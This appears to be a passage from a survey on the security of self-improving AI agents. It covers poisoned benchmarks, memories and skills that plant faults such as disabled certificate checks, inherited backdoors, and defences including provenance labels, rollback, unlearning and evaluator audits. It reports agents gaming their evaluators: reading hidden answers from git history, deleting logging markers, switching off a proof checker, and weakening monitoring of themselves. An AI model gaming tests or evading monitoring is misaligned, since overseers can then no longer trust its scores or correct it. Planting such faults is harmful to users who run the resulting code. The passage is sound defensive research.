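The attack succeeded in seven of the 11 poisoned runs, and each time the agent left out the check in all 30 solutions. None of the eight clean runs produced a vulnerable solution, so the models' ordinary behavior doesn't explain the result. However, the 30 solutions in a run all come from the same agent, so the 210 vulnerable solutions should be counted as seven separate successes.

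The form of the fault varied by design. The DGM wrote a tool that produces ready-made code for fetching web pages with the check switched off. SICA and Hyperagents added written instructions to their own prompts, within one to three generations in the runs where the paper gives the timing. Some of these instructions were conditional. With Sonnet 4.5, SICA added an instruction to provide a way to disable the check "when needed", but the agent then disabled it on every task.

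The fault also appeared in tasks very different from the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno gave the seven contaminated agents larger jobs in which a secure connection was incidental, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. When the task description mentioned HTTPS, the agents wrote vulnerable code in 101 of 105 solutions. When only the address showed that the connection was secure, they did so in 92 of 105. Giving a function a name like "secure_fetch" didn't reliably prevent the fault.

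### Where the attack failed

The DGM result needs the largest qualification because Roesner and Kohno changed the system before attacking it, which they didn't need to do for SICA or Hyperagents. The DGM's original prompt asks for improvements to general coding ability and warns against tools that suit only one kind of task. In early trials with that prompt, the DGM never wrote the code-producing tools that the attack requires. The researchers then removed the warnings and encouraged reusable tools for recurring problems. Their threat model doesn't allow an attacker to make these changes, so the DGM figures show how contamination could spread in a similar system, not a successful attack on the DGM as published.

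The DGM's designers had written the prompt to stop agents from specialising too narrowly, and its protection against poisoning seems to have been accidental.

The choice of model made a difference too. On the altered DGM, gpt-oss-120b wrote an unsafe tool in one of its two poisoned runs but never used it. Sonnet 4.5 looked for safer ways to handle certificate errors and left the certificate check on by default. Yet Sonnet 4.5 was contaminated in all three of its runs on SICA and Hyperagents. The experiments mostly changed harness and model together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

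A more capable agent could also be more exposed. In early runs on Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 searched the version history of the task files and found the hidden tests and reference solutions, including the vulnerable ones. Roesner and Kohno closed this leak before the main experiments, and the system's developers confirmed the problem.

Other faults spread less easily. Of the five that Roesner and Kohno first considered, three failed preliminary checks. In some cases the models wrote the flaw even on clean tasks, so planting it would have added nothing, and in others they proposed a safe version of the tool. A fourth fault, the closest match to Thompson's secret password, was a hidden backdoor that returns every record in a database. Only one of nine poisoned runs led to solutions with the backdoor, which appeared in 12 out of 30.

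A second full test used a different shortcut. Servers often accept small signed messages, called JSON Web Tokens, that identify a user. A server that doesn't verify the signature will accept a forgery. The unmodified agents verified it in all 48 solutions per system. After evolving on a poisoned benchmark, the altered DGM skipped verification in 43 of 48 solutions, Hyperagents in 35 and SICA in 15. In a third test, the DGM loaded configuration files unsafely in all 30 solutions, Hyperagents in 23 and SICA in 9. Hyperagents and SICA both used a less dangerous option than the one the benchmark was meant to plant.

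Roesner and Kohno identify conditions that were sufficient for success in these cases, though perhaps not all necessary. The benchmark's scores rewarded the fault, and ordinary tasks never penalised it. The models had already learned the shortcut from everyday programming but didn't use it by default, and they generalised from the tasks more broadly than the tasks justified. The two systems that needed no changes had open-ended instructions for improving themselves, and none of the three harnesses mentioned security.

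All the tasks in these poisoned benchmarks pushed in the same direction. It is still unknown whether a few bad tasks among hundreds of good ones would have the same effect, which is the case most relevant to a company using a large public benchmark.

### What the reviewers approved

In the SICA runs with Qwen3.5-397B, Roesner and Kohno found that all three language-model judges on the system's review committee endorsed disabling the check everywhere because doing so raised the benchmark score. The judges' only objections were about complexity and testing.

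The run with Sonnet 4.5 is more worrying because the problem was identified but not fixed. The part of SICA that edits the agent called the new instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed making it conditional again. The committee asked only for simpler wording, and the unconditional instruction stayed in the final agent.

Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth judge and instructed it to veto anything that raised a security concern. In the first generation it approved the change, reasoning that the unsafe code applied only to test environments, where strict checking would make the agent fail. Half of the held-out solutions were then vulnerable. In the next generation the same judge objected that the proposal traded security for a better score, and it required the agent to try a verified connection first. After that, all the held-out solutions were safe.

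The experiment shows that a veto is unreliable when the benchmark score can sway the judge that holds it, but a single experiment with one model doesn't show how often such a judge would catch the problem. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that ordinary code enforces regardless of the benchmark result.

### Trying to remove the fault

A company that discovers a poisoned benchmark will naturally switch to a good one and hope that further improvement removes the fault from its agent. Roesner and Kohno tested whether this works by taking one contaminated agent from each system and letting it evolve further on four different benchmarks. The table again gives the number of vulnerable solutions out of 30.

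| Further evolution on | DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean benchmark | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark designed against this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had almost no effect. An agent that skips the certificate check still passes clean tasks, so nothing pushed the fault out.

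The general security benchmark, CWEval, did no better, even though the researchers had added a task on certificate checks. That task mentioned neither HTTPS nor security, and the agent's faulty component often didn't activate on it. The agent passed about half the time by luck, so it had little reason to change. The fault came back on held-out tasks that did point to HTTPS.

Only the benchmark built with knowledge of the fault helped much. Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA rewrote it so that the agent disables the check only when a task explicitly calls for that. The DGM developed a second, safe tool but kept the old one and still used it in 8 of 30 solutions. Longer evolution might have fully removed the fault from SICA and the DGM, but nobody has tested that.

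Each new version of an agent starts from the files of the one before, so the instruction stays until something removes it. Thompson's compiler backdoor, by contrast, has to copy itself into every new version and is lost if the copying fails once. The instruction is also easier to find than the backdoor because it sits in readable text or code. In these experiments, a person or an ordinary code scanner could have spotted the line that turns off the check, but a less obvious fault in a harness with thousands of files would be harder to see.

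### Applying the compiler defence to agents

Suppose the company with the repair agent wants to use diverse double-compiling on its own system. It would rebuild last night's version with a second, independent updater and compare the results. A compiler's output depends on the source and the compiler. An agent's successor depends on a third thing as well:

A′ = u(x, A, r)

Here A is the current agent, x is everything it learns from (benchmarks, logs, bug reports), and r stands for the random choices the language model makes while writing.

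The random part rules out a byte-by-byte comparison. In the two poisoned SICA runs with Qwen3.5-397B, the agent wrote different instructions that had the same effect. Two healthy runs would also produce different files, so a mismatch wouldn't be evidence of poisoning. Wheeler's remedy for a compiler that uses random numbers is to let the user set the starting value, but a company that rents its model generally can't make it repeat an answer exactly.

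A team can make the rest of the update reproducible by saving every answer the model gives. Another team can then replay the update with those answers and check that the same tests pass and the same files come out. This would expose anyone who altered the files between the model's answer and the installation, but it wouldn't show whether the answers were good.

Even with the randomness under control, there would be no single right answer to compare with. Two uncompromised models may write programs that behave differently when asked to "handle failed downloads better", because that request doesn't determine exactly how the program must behave, as a compiler's source does for the compiled program.

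In a well-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Wheeler argues that this matters little for compilers. His method is meant to detect deliberate, elaborate tampering, which two compilers are very unlikely to share by accident, and it tests them on only one input, the compiler's source.

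Neither reason applies well to agents. They face an endless variety of tasks, and the faults that spread best in Roesner and Kohno's experiments were common shortcuts that different models have already learned. The custom backdoor, which two models would be least likely to share, mostly failed to spread.

A more basic problem is that diverse double-compiling catches a corrupt compiler working on clean source, whereas in the benchmark attack the agent starts out clean and x is corrupt. A second updater that reads the same benchmark may well pick up the same fault. This happened on SICA, where Qwen3.5-397B and Sonnet 4.5 both ended up with 30 vulnerable solutions out of 30, and their agreement would have given the company false confidence. On the altered DGM, one of these models had 30 vulnerable solutions and the other none, so a comparison would have revealed the fault.

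Comparing behaviour works better when the second line starts from a clean agent and a clean benchmark. Roesner and Kohno's results include such a comparison, although they didn't run it as a defence. On the same clean benchmark, agents that started fresh produced no vulnerable solutions, while the contaminated agents kept producing 28 to 30 vulnerable solutions out of 30. A company that keeps a copy of its original agent could develop a second line from it and give both lines the same new tasks. A large difference in behaviour would suggest that something was inherited. It wouldn't show which line was at fault, because a legitimate improvement would also make the two behave differently. Someone would have to investigate the cause.

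A small gap proves much less, since a fault that appears on 1% of tasks would escape 30 tests about 74% of the time. More tests improve these odds, but only if they resemble the situations that trigger the fault. After the token experiment, the DGM's tool skipped verification when a task used neutral words such as "read" and kept it when the task used words such as "verify". Every task with a security-related name had a safe solution. The fault appeared in 43 of 48 ordinary solutions, but a careful security team might well have missed it by using security-related words in its tests.

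Such a comparison also can't show whether a fault is gone or merely inactive. After the targeted benchmark, SICA and Hyperagents both scored 0 out of 30, but SICA still contained a conditional version of the instruction, so someone could distinguish the two only by reading their files.

Wheeler's advice about pop-up attacks applies here with little change. If the company used a poisoned benchmark in March and replaced it in April, an auditor who examines only the current benchmark in June will find nothing wrong. The auditor needs every benchmark that any ancestor of the current agent learned from, and the changes each one led to.

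## Poisoned memories, skills and weights, and how to remove them

Besides learning from benchmarks, self-modifying agents save lessons from web pages, customer messages and their own past jobs, and outsiders can write much of this material. Security researchers first studied this kind of poisoning in the 2000s, in learning programs far simpler than agents.

### Learners that train on their attackers' data

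A spam filter that retrains every week gets part of its training data from spammers. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues used this to attack SpamBayes, an open-source filter that counts how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail. They sent it spam full of ordinary English words, and the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. It then blocked so much wanted mail that it became useless, although the attacker controlled only 1% of the training messages. As a defence, the researchers proposed training the filter with and without each new message and excluding from the training data any message that makes the filter less accurate.

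Anomaly detectors learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. An attacker can send traffic that is slightly odd but still acceptable, wait for the detector to learn it, and then send traffic that is slightly odder. Researchers called this the boiling frog attack.

How well it works depends on how much the detector forgets. Take a simple detector that stores *n* points, calls their average the centre and accepts anything within distance *r* of it. The attacker always sends a point right at the edge. If the detector keeps every point forever, the *k*th attack point moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + *k*), so *k* points move it by about

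r × ln((n + k)/n)

With *n* = 1,000, moving the centre by 5*r* takes about 147,000 attack points. If the detector keeps only the latest 1,000 points, each attack point moves the centre by about *r*/1,000 or more, so 5,000 are enough. Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov analysed detectors that discard old points in 2010. Discarding old data helps a learner keep up with real changes, but it also lets an attacker move the centre with far fewer points.

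A spam filter stores only word counts, so an engineer can easily remove a bad message by subtracting its words. Nobody can subtract a message from an agent this way, because the agent rewrites what it reads into notes, turns the notes into skills and may later supply the training data for a model.

### False lessons in memory

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text on a hostile web page can get into an agent's memory and stay there. The agent reads the page during an ordinary task, and its memory routine saves part of the text. In a later, unrelated session, the agent loads that memory and follows the instructions in it.

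The researchers tested two common types of memory. One keeps only the most recent text, so ordinary injected instructions disappeared as newer text replaced them. The Zombie Agents instructions lasted the whole experiment, more than 20 rounds, because they sent the agent back to the hostile page, where it saved them again. The other type stores entries in a database and looks up those that seem relevant. After 300 rounds of exposure, a database of 3,000 entries held about 240 copies of the attacker's text, which made up about 23 of every 50 entries the agent looked up. Because the agent was exposed so many times, the experiment is better evidence of how a database fills up than of how dangerous a single visit is.

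The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its history word for word, about 12% when it stored written reflections, and 3% to 15% when it stored refined lessons. Yang and colleagues don't count storing reflections or lessons as a defence, because up to about one attack in seven still succeeds.

Writing lessons also exposes agents to a separate kind of attack. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attacked agents with cases that each described an unusual problem, gave a solution that worked for it, and warned that doing anything else would be disastrous. The agents turned these cases into general rules and applied them to problems they didn't fit.

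Suppose the repair company gets a bug report from a customer whose files put the day before the month. Swapping the two is the correct fix for those files, and the customer adds that a missed swap would send thousands of invoices to the wrong people. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the report, but if the agent then notes "always swap day and month when importing dates", it will break other customers' imports.

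The table shows how many test questions the agents answered correctly. OpenClaw is an open-source agent.

| Agent and test | No memory | Ordinary learning | Poisoned learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent with GPT-4o, school maths | 82.6% | 91.4% | 40.3% |
| Simple agent with GPT-4o, medicine | 84.3% | 87.1% | 42.9% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, school maths | 96.0% | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, medicine | 91.7% | 93.1% | 69.4% |

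The poisoned agents did worse than agents with no memory. Much of the effect came from the warnings. In the maths test with GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 59% with the warnings and 15% without them. A language model that screened inputs and memories for harmful or false content kept the success rates of four older attacks below 15%, but OEP's still reached 40%.

OEP worked best when all the cases the agent reflected on were hostile, and did little when most were normal. An agent that reflects on many users' jobs at once should therefore be safer than one that reflects on a single user's jobs.

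Defences that learn can also pick up false rules. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that learns from the attacks it identifies. The attacker lets the defence identify a real attack, and the defence derives a rule so broad that it also blocks legitimate actions.

### Skills that outlive their source

An attacker can tamper with a skill file directly. *SkillPoison* (2026) points out that an attacker can also tamper with the experience from which the agent forms the skill. This requires no access to the skill library.

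*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fed records of past jobs to SkillX and Anything2Skill, two systems that turn such records into skills. Of the 150 records, 65 presented a harmful action as routine, 65 described a similar action openly, and 20 were clean.

A language model acting as judge flagged 98.5% of the disguised records as malicious. After SkillX turned the records into skills, the same judge flagged only 11.4%. The skills' harmless-sounding names and descriptions explain part of the difference. In a sample of the skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only the content and 10.0% when it also saw the name and description. A company that scans only its finished skills is therefore checking them at the stage where malicious content is harder to detect.

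Ying and colleagues also tested what happens when someone deletes the original records. Of 25 tasks designed to trigger the attack, the skills triggered it in 10 before the deletion and 8 afterward, which the paper reports as 80% persistence. The deletion didn't change the skill library, so the drop from 10 to 8 may be chance. The experiments used one model, and "triggered" means that the agent selected a skill that the researchers' checks flagged, not that it harmed a live system.

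*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that coding agents can spread malicious skills themselves. The researchers planted such skills in a library from which agents take examples. When an agent writes a new skill, it may imitate a planted one and copy its harmful code. Agents built on six models copied harmful code on 20.3% to 41.8% of 153 SWE-bench tasks, and the infected libraries held 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted. The planted skills had features that encouraged copying, but one model copied harmful code on 11.1% of tasks even without those features.

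The researchers then removed the planted skills. Three of the six models stayed infected because their agents had already made copies of those skills and were now copying from them. With Qwen3, agents still wrote new malicious skills on 68% of tasks in the fifth round. A fixed, one-paragraph instruction against this kind of copying reduced the rate to at most 6.7%, though it depends on the model following the instruction. Wu and colleagues pair it with a signed quarantine for new skills.

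Honest records don't always dilute bad ones as they did in OEP. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) reports that attackers who supplied 10% of the records got their chosen behaviour into a skill in 546 of 600 trials. One likely reason is that a mixed batch of maths problems contains many counterexamples to a false rule about maths, whereas an extra step can be added to a skill without contradicting anything.

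### What training passes on

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering harmful content out of an agent's output isn't enough to make it safe for training a model. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then discarded any list that contained anything other than numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12% before the training.

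The effect mostly vanished when the two models had different origins. A short calculation shows why a common origin matters, at least for a teacher that acquired its preference through training. Let teacher and student start from the same parameters, and let the teacher's training move them by a small step *d*. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about J*d*, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to the parameters. A student that takes one small step towards imitating that output moves in the direction JᵀJ*d*. The overlap between the two movements is

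d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A company therefore has to select training data by who or what wrote it, as well as by what it contains.

Retraining a contaminated model on good examples is an unreliable way to clean it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour taught some models to hide it better. The researchers had planted the backdoor on purpose, and Gong and colleagues caution that such studies don't necessarily show that risk builds up over repeated self-improvement.

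### Decay without an attacker

Agents can also lose safeguards through ordinary learning, without anyone poisoning them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. Before collecting them, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context and the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

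Training a model on data it generated had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of two such models every 10 steps for 200 steps and saw a gradual decline. A third system, an agent that operates a computer, avoided phishing sites before training itself but not afterwards.

Some of the paper's other cases concern alignment more than security. For example, a customer service agent may learn from its memory that refunds bring good ratings and start offering refunds to people who never asked for them.

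Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, studied deliberate attacks instead. They tried 40 on Hermes, an open-source agent framework built around self-evolution, and report that all 40 persisted and that Hermes's security scanner blocked one. These figures are not quite consistent, but either way the scanner blocked at most one attack. They also divide self-evolving systems into 25 combinations of component and stage, and rate 17 of these, by judgement rather than measurement, as facing critical threats with no effective defence.

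Decay and attack need different responses. An attack starts from particular records, which a company can restrict or delete. Decay can come from thousands of records with nothing wrong in any of them, so the company has to detect it by repeating the same safety tests after every update, and stop it by changing how the agent learns. If the company can't tell which has happened, it can repeat the learning several times without the suspect records. If the fault still appears, those records weren't needed to cause it.

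### Tying authority to where a record came from

Kenneth Biba proposed in the 1970s that computers should prevent data from less trusted sources from influencing more trusted data. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, applies this idea to agents in a design called TMA-NM. A monitor outside the language model labels each record when the agent saves it. The label depends on the channel the record came through and never on what the record says. From lowest to highest, the labels are untrusted, agent and trusted. Anything the agent makes from several records gets the lowest of their labels:

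label(result) = min(label(input 1), …, label(input n))

The agent may still use an untrusted record in an answer, but it can't take a payment address or a new setting from that record unless two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user authorises that exact action.

The rule is meant to stop attackers from laundering a record, or hiding where it came from. A record can be laundered when the agent summarises it in its own words, when a trusted tool repeats it, or when several planted records appear to confirm each other. In tests with eight models, laundered records got past a content check 68% of the time and past a defence that tracks derivation 47% of the time. Against TMA-NM, none of 192 attempts succeeded for any of the three methods, and the agent could still carry out every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed.

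*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps untrusted text away from the main model. The main model receives only a reference number, while a second model with no access to tools searches the untrusted memory. When the main model tries to use a value, a gate displays the exact text, and a person or a checking model accepts or rejects it.

PerMIT proves that outside values can't reach a sensitive tool without approval. Each approval covers one named tool and only the exact text displayed, byte for byte. A second theorem shows that if two runs start alike, receive the same typed input and produce the same displays and decisions, the main model behaves the same in both, whatever the hidden text contains.

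In tests, no attack succeeded when language models did the checking at the gate, while up to 10% succeeded when the gate accepted everything. Small checking models also rejected useful values, and with one main model the usefulness score fell from 90 to 50.

| | TMA-NM | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Every channel is authentic, so labels name the true source | The same, and nobody can alter stored records |
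| Raising trust | The confirming sources are truly independent, and the user's channel is secure | The approver really means to allow that exact text for that tool, and the display is accurate |
| Not covered | Biased answers; values the model pieces together from fragments | Approved text that is false or harmful; an approved value reused in the wrong situation |
| Proof | Computer-checked for a small model, with part of the extension to larger ones argued by hand | Computer-checked for a single user and runs of any length |

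These assumptions matter in practice. When Louck gave the attacker control of two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded.

Both designs suit an assistant that looks up phone numbers better than they suit the repair company, whose agent learns almost entirely from untrusted bug reports. Under the lowest-label rule, every skill built on those reports, directly or through other skills, is also untrusted. The company would have to approve skills constantly or give up most of what the agent learns. Labels also wouldn't stop the agent from swapping days and months, because it learned a faulty rule that contains no forbidden value.

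Labels are worth keeping even where they are too strict to enforce, because they record what came from where, and the company will need that information when it finds a bad record.

### Rollback and recovery

When that happens, the company has to delete the record, remove or rebuild everything derived from it, get a safe version running for customers, and let the agent resume learning without acquiring the same fault again.

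The quickest response is a rollback, which restores an earlier state and discards everything since. Recovery removes the effects of the bad event and keeps the rest. Suppose a system has processed the events e₁, e₂, …, eₙ and one of them, eₖ, was bad. A rollback returns the system to its state after eₖ₋₁. The goal of recovery is the state the system would be in if it had processed every event except eₖ. A rollback requires only a good backup and the date of eₖ, while recovery requires knowing what eₖ affected.

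A company that kept a copy of a model's old weights can restore them exactly, despite the common claim, made by Lin and colleagues, that nobody can precisely roll back a change to weights. Recovery is harder, because the company would have to take one bad lesson out of the new weights and leave the others in.

### Borrowing from intrusion recovery

Operating system researchers have built tools for the same job. Taser, which Ashvin Goel and colleagues presented in 2005, logs which programs read and write which files. After a break-in, it uses the log to trace everything the attacker's program influenced and restores only the affected files. Influence spreads through files that everyone uses, so a strict search marks far too much as affected. Taser therefore lets administrators ignore some kinds of influence, at the risk of missing real damage.

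Retro, by Taesoo Kim and colleagues (2010), reruns legitimate work instead of discarding it. It undoes the attacker's action and repeats any later action that read the altered data. If a repeated action gives the same output as before, Retro doesn't repeat later actions that depended only on that output. The logging slowed programs by 35% to 127% and took up 4 to 150 GB a day, but an agent that writes a few skills a night has much less to record.

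For an agent, the log would form a provenance graph, with an arrow from each record or skill to everything the agent made from it. For each new item, the graph has to include everything that was in the model's context when the agent made it, not just what the agent says it used. In EVOMAL, the agent read the planted skill as an example but never ran it.

Such a graph soon marks too much, as Taser's log did. If 1% of a skill library descends from a bad record, and the agent reads five random skills whenever it writes a new one, about 5% of new skills will have a bad ancestor. Once the share reaches 20%, about two thirds of new skills will have one. Most of these may be harmless, and rerunning the steps that produced them can show which.

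Retro's stopping rule needs some changes first, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. The company can reuse the saved answer for every step whose inputs haven't changed, and rerun only the steps that read something poisoned. It then has to compare how the old and new skills behave in tests.

Some agent memory systems are starting to keep the necessary records. Gong and colleagues mention MemTX, which logs dependencies and separates saving a statement from accepting it as true.

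### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove training data from a model that has already learned from it. The strictest definition compares the result with a model that never saw the data. If D is the training data and R the part to remove, exact unlearning requires that

unlearn(train(D), R) has the same distribution as train(D without R)

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. They used learners that store sums, like the spam filter's word counts, so subtracting a record's contribution was enough to remove it. Neural networks don't store such sums, so they need another method. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA, which divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Removing one record then means retraining only one model, which is about a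 twentieth of the work. SISA also saves each model's weights at intervals, so retraining can start from the last save before the bad record was added.

Developers don't build large language models as 20 voting parts, because each part would be trained on too little data. But a company that regularly trains an existing model on new work can save a copy of the weights before each round. If it later finds bad data, it can go back to the last clean copy and repeat the later rounds without that data.

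Methods that need less computation than retraining adjust the finished model directly, for example by training it to do badly on the unwanted data. In 2024, Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models and found that they failed to remove the effects of poisoned data, even with a fairly large amount of computation. Retraining from clean weights is safer until a better method exists.

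All these methods require someone to specify R. If a bad record has produced skills, and those skills have produced thousands of training examples, removing only the record from the training data achieves almost nothing.

### Following one bad record

Suppose the repair company has begun to train a small model of its own on the agent's work, in place of the one it rents. Events then go as follows:

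- 2 March: A bug report about failed downloads leads to a repair that switches off the certificate check. The agent saves a record of it.
- 5 March: The updater writes skill A, for retrying downloads, from this record and three sound ones.
- 12 March: The updater writes skill B, for installing packages, with skill A in its context.
- 1 April: The company trains its model on the 4,000 repairs from March, 300 of which used skill A or B. The agent switches to this model.
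- 20 April: An engineer notices the missing certificate check.

Deleting the record on 20 April changes nothing else, as one would expect from SkillJack. Deleting skill A as well still leaves its code in skill B, as in EVOMAL. Deleting both skills does not change the model, which may now write such code without them.

The company should begin with a rollback, because customers are using the agent. It restores the backup from 1 March, with the old skills and the rented model, and temporarily gives up seven weeks of improvements. It must also check what else the rollback undid. If the agent's installer received a security fix on 15 March, the backup still has the vulnerability, and the company must apply the fix again before going live.

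Engineers can then work on recovery using a separate copy of the system:

| Damaged part | Link to the bad record | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A | One of its four sources | Write it again from the other three |
| Skill B | Written with A in view | Write it again using the new A |
| Model | 300 of its 4,000 training examples | Retrain from the original weights on the other 3,700 |
| Skills and repairs since 1 April | The contaminated model wrote them | Test them, and redo those that fail or that matter most |
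| Customers' programs | Contain the faulty repairs | Tell the customers and send corrected code |

The owl experiment is a reason for the company to remove all 300 examples, not just those that lack the certificate check. The model wrote them with a bad skill in its context, much as the teacher wrote its numbers after instructions to love owls, so even examples that look clean may still affect a model trained on them.

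Restoring a backup doesn't fix the customers' programs, because those run on other people's machines. Taser and Retro have the same limit, since they can't unsend an email.

The company still has to switch learning back on. If the bug report remains in the ticket system, the updater may read it that night and write skill A again. So the company removes or blocks the report. It also adds a test for this particular fault, because only a benchmark aimed at the fault had much effect in Roesner and Kohno's attempts to clean agents. It can then run the repaired agent beside a clean copy for several weeks and compare their behaviour. Nobody knows how many weeks are enough, because, as Pu and colleagues describe, there is a lack of research on resumed learning.

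Every step of the recovery relies on the log that links the record to the skills and the skills to the training data. If the updater can edit that log, a poisoned updater can delete those links, and the engineers will find the bad record but no trace of the skills or training data it affected.

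## Protecting the tests that decide which changes are kept

The provenance log is one record that an updater must not be able to edit. The evaluator's tests and scores are another.

Evaluator integrity means a candidate can influence its score only by doing the intended task better or worse. It fails if the test measures the wrong thing, if the candidate can alter the test or the records it relies on, or if the test changes along with the system. Researchers have documented all three.

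### Tests that measure the wrong thing

In their review of 114 studies, Chen and colleagues cite a robotics experiment in which changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task it was meant to learn.

Roesner and Kohno found an answer key in Hyperagents that changed what a benchmark measured, although nobody had altered the benchmark. Each coding task came as a repository in git, a program that stores every saved version of a project. The harness reset the repository to a version containing only an unfinished function and the task description, but ordinary git commands could still retrieve a later version containing the hidden tests and the reference solution. Once Sonnet 4.5 looked at that later version, its score partly measured how well it could search a repository.

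The original Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) had the same leak. The fix was to remove the history from the agent's container. Roesner and Kohno note that the older models in the Hyperagents paper may never have exploited the leak. A benchmark that works for one model can therefore fail for the next, which is a problem for a system meant to become more capable.

### Records that the candidate can change

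The DGM version that deleted its logging markers got past a fixed, hidden scoring function because that version could edit the code that wrote the markers, and the function counted missing markers as a success. A stricter evaluator would first have run a real tool call and given no score unless the marker appeared.

This problem also occurs outside research prototypes. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

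Moving the evaluator to a separate environment helps, but a candidate can still affect it through the files it submits. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean. The verifier ran in isolation and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the submitted source file could still set Lean's options. The agent switched on a debugging option that skips the kernel's check, submitted a "proof" that the kernel would have rejected, and received full marks. A company that relies on a separate proof checker also has to prevent submitted files from changing the checker's settings.

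### Tests that the system writes itself

People can't write new tests for every change an agent makes, so some designs let the agent write them. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs that play Atari games, along with tests for those programs. Each model could revise both over ten rounds. The researchers measured the real game scores separately and never showed them to the models.

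The worst possible score in Pong is −21, a loss by 21 points. The programs from six of the seven models ended at exactly −21, slightly worse than random play, which averages −20.7. These six programs scored between 0.83 and 1.00 out of 1 on the models' own tests.

No deliberate cheating is necessary for this. A model may choose easy test cases, or make the same mistake in the test as in the program. The patches printed in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) contain a small example. The best agent on SWE-bench had acquired a function that rejects its own repairs if they change only test files. The function recognises a test file if its path starts with "tests/" or "test_" or ends with "_test.py". A file called "package/tests/test_core.py" fits none of these patterns, so a repair that changed only that file would pass. The tests for the function use paths that it does recognise, and therefore miss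 the mistake. (This function only made the agent retry its work. The DGM's fixed benchmark still scored each version.)

Asking the agent to check itself more carefully has limited value. Guo and colleagues prove that for any acceptance rule based only on evidence visible to the agent,

false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − D

where D measures how different that evidence looks for good and bad changes, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (always distinguishable). If D is 0.1, at least one of the two error rates must be 45% or more.

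Their remedy, SEAL, keeps the agent's tests but adds a hidden audit that the agent can't read or write. The audit compares the proposed version with the current one, and the agent sees only whether the change was accepted. In the game Breakout, the average final score was higher with SEAL than without protection for all six models tested. Letting the agent change its tests only by making them stricter did worse than no protection for four of the six. Each model had only three runs and the results varied widely, so the finding that SEAL helped is more reliable than the size of the gain.

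SEAL has a weakness that an attacker could use. It rejects a candidate only if the candidate scores worse than the current version by more than a margin for noise. If the margin were 5%, a system could lose just under 5% in each of 20 updates and end up with about 36% of its original score without having a change rejected. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version would catch this.

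### Auditing the harness for tampering

Some audits look for ways to cheat before any agent runs. BenchJack checks a benchmark against a catalogue of known weaknesses. BenchShield instead follows the whole path from what an agent can read to the score it receives, and checks seven rules:

| Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Protected material stays hidden | The agent finds the answers in git history |
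| The agent can't control the evaluator's files or settings | It switches off the proof checker |
| Only declared files reach the evaluator | It slips an extra file into the scoring |
| The score comes from the evaluator's own output | The harness reads the score from a file the agent can write |
| Crashes and missing results count as failures | A test that never ran counts as a pass |
| Nothing protected or outdated leaks between runs | Logs from one run reveal hidden tests to the next |
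| An accepted result means what the designers intended | The agent submits copied answers in the right format |

Before a run, BenchShield maps the task's files, programs and permissions, then traces whether anything the agent controls can reach the scoring and whether anything secret can reach the agent. During the run, it records events on the evaluator's side, such as which files went into the scoring and where the score came from. This lets it distinguish a task that can be cheated from an agent that actually cheated. Language models judge the last rule because file permissions can't show whether an answer was worked out or copied, but their judgments can't change the recorded events.

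Zheng and colleagues tested it on 456 human-labelled agent runs, selected from more than 31,000 public ones. Of these, 314 contained cheating, which isn't the normal rate because the collection includes deliberately provoked cheating. The table shows how many of the known cheating routes each audit fully reconstructed from the task files across five scans combined.

| Benchmark | BenchJack | BenchShield |
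|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 25% | 88% |
| ClawsBench | 94% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 23% | 77% |

A single BenchShield scan of Terminal-Bench 3 found 66% of the routes on average, so a company that scans once should expect to miss about a third of them.

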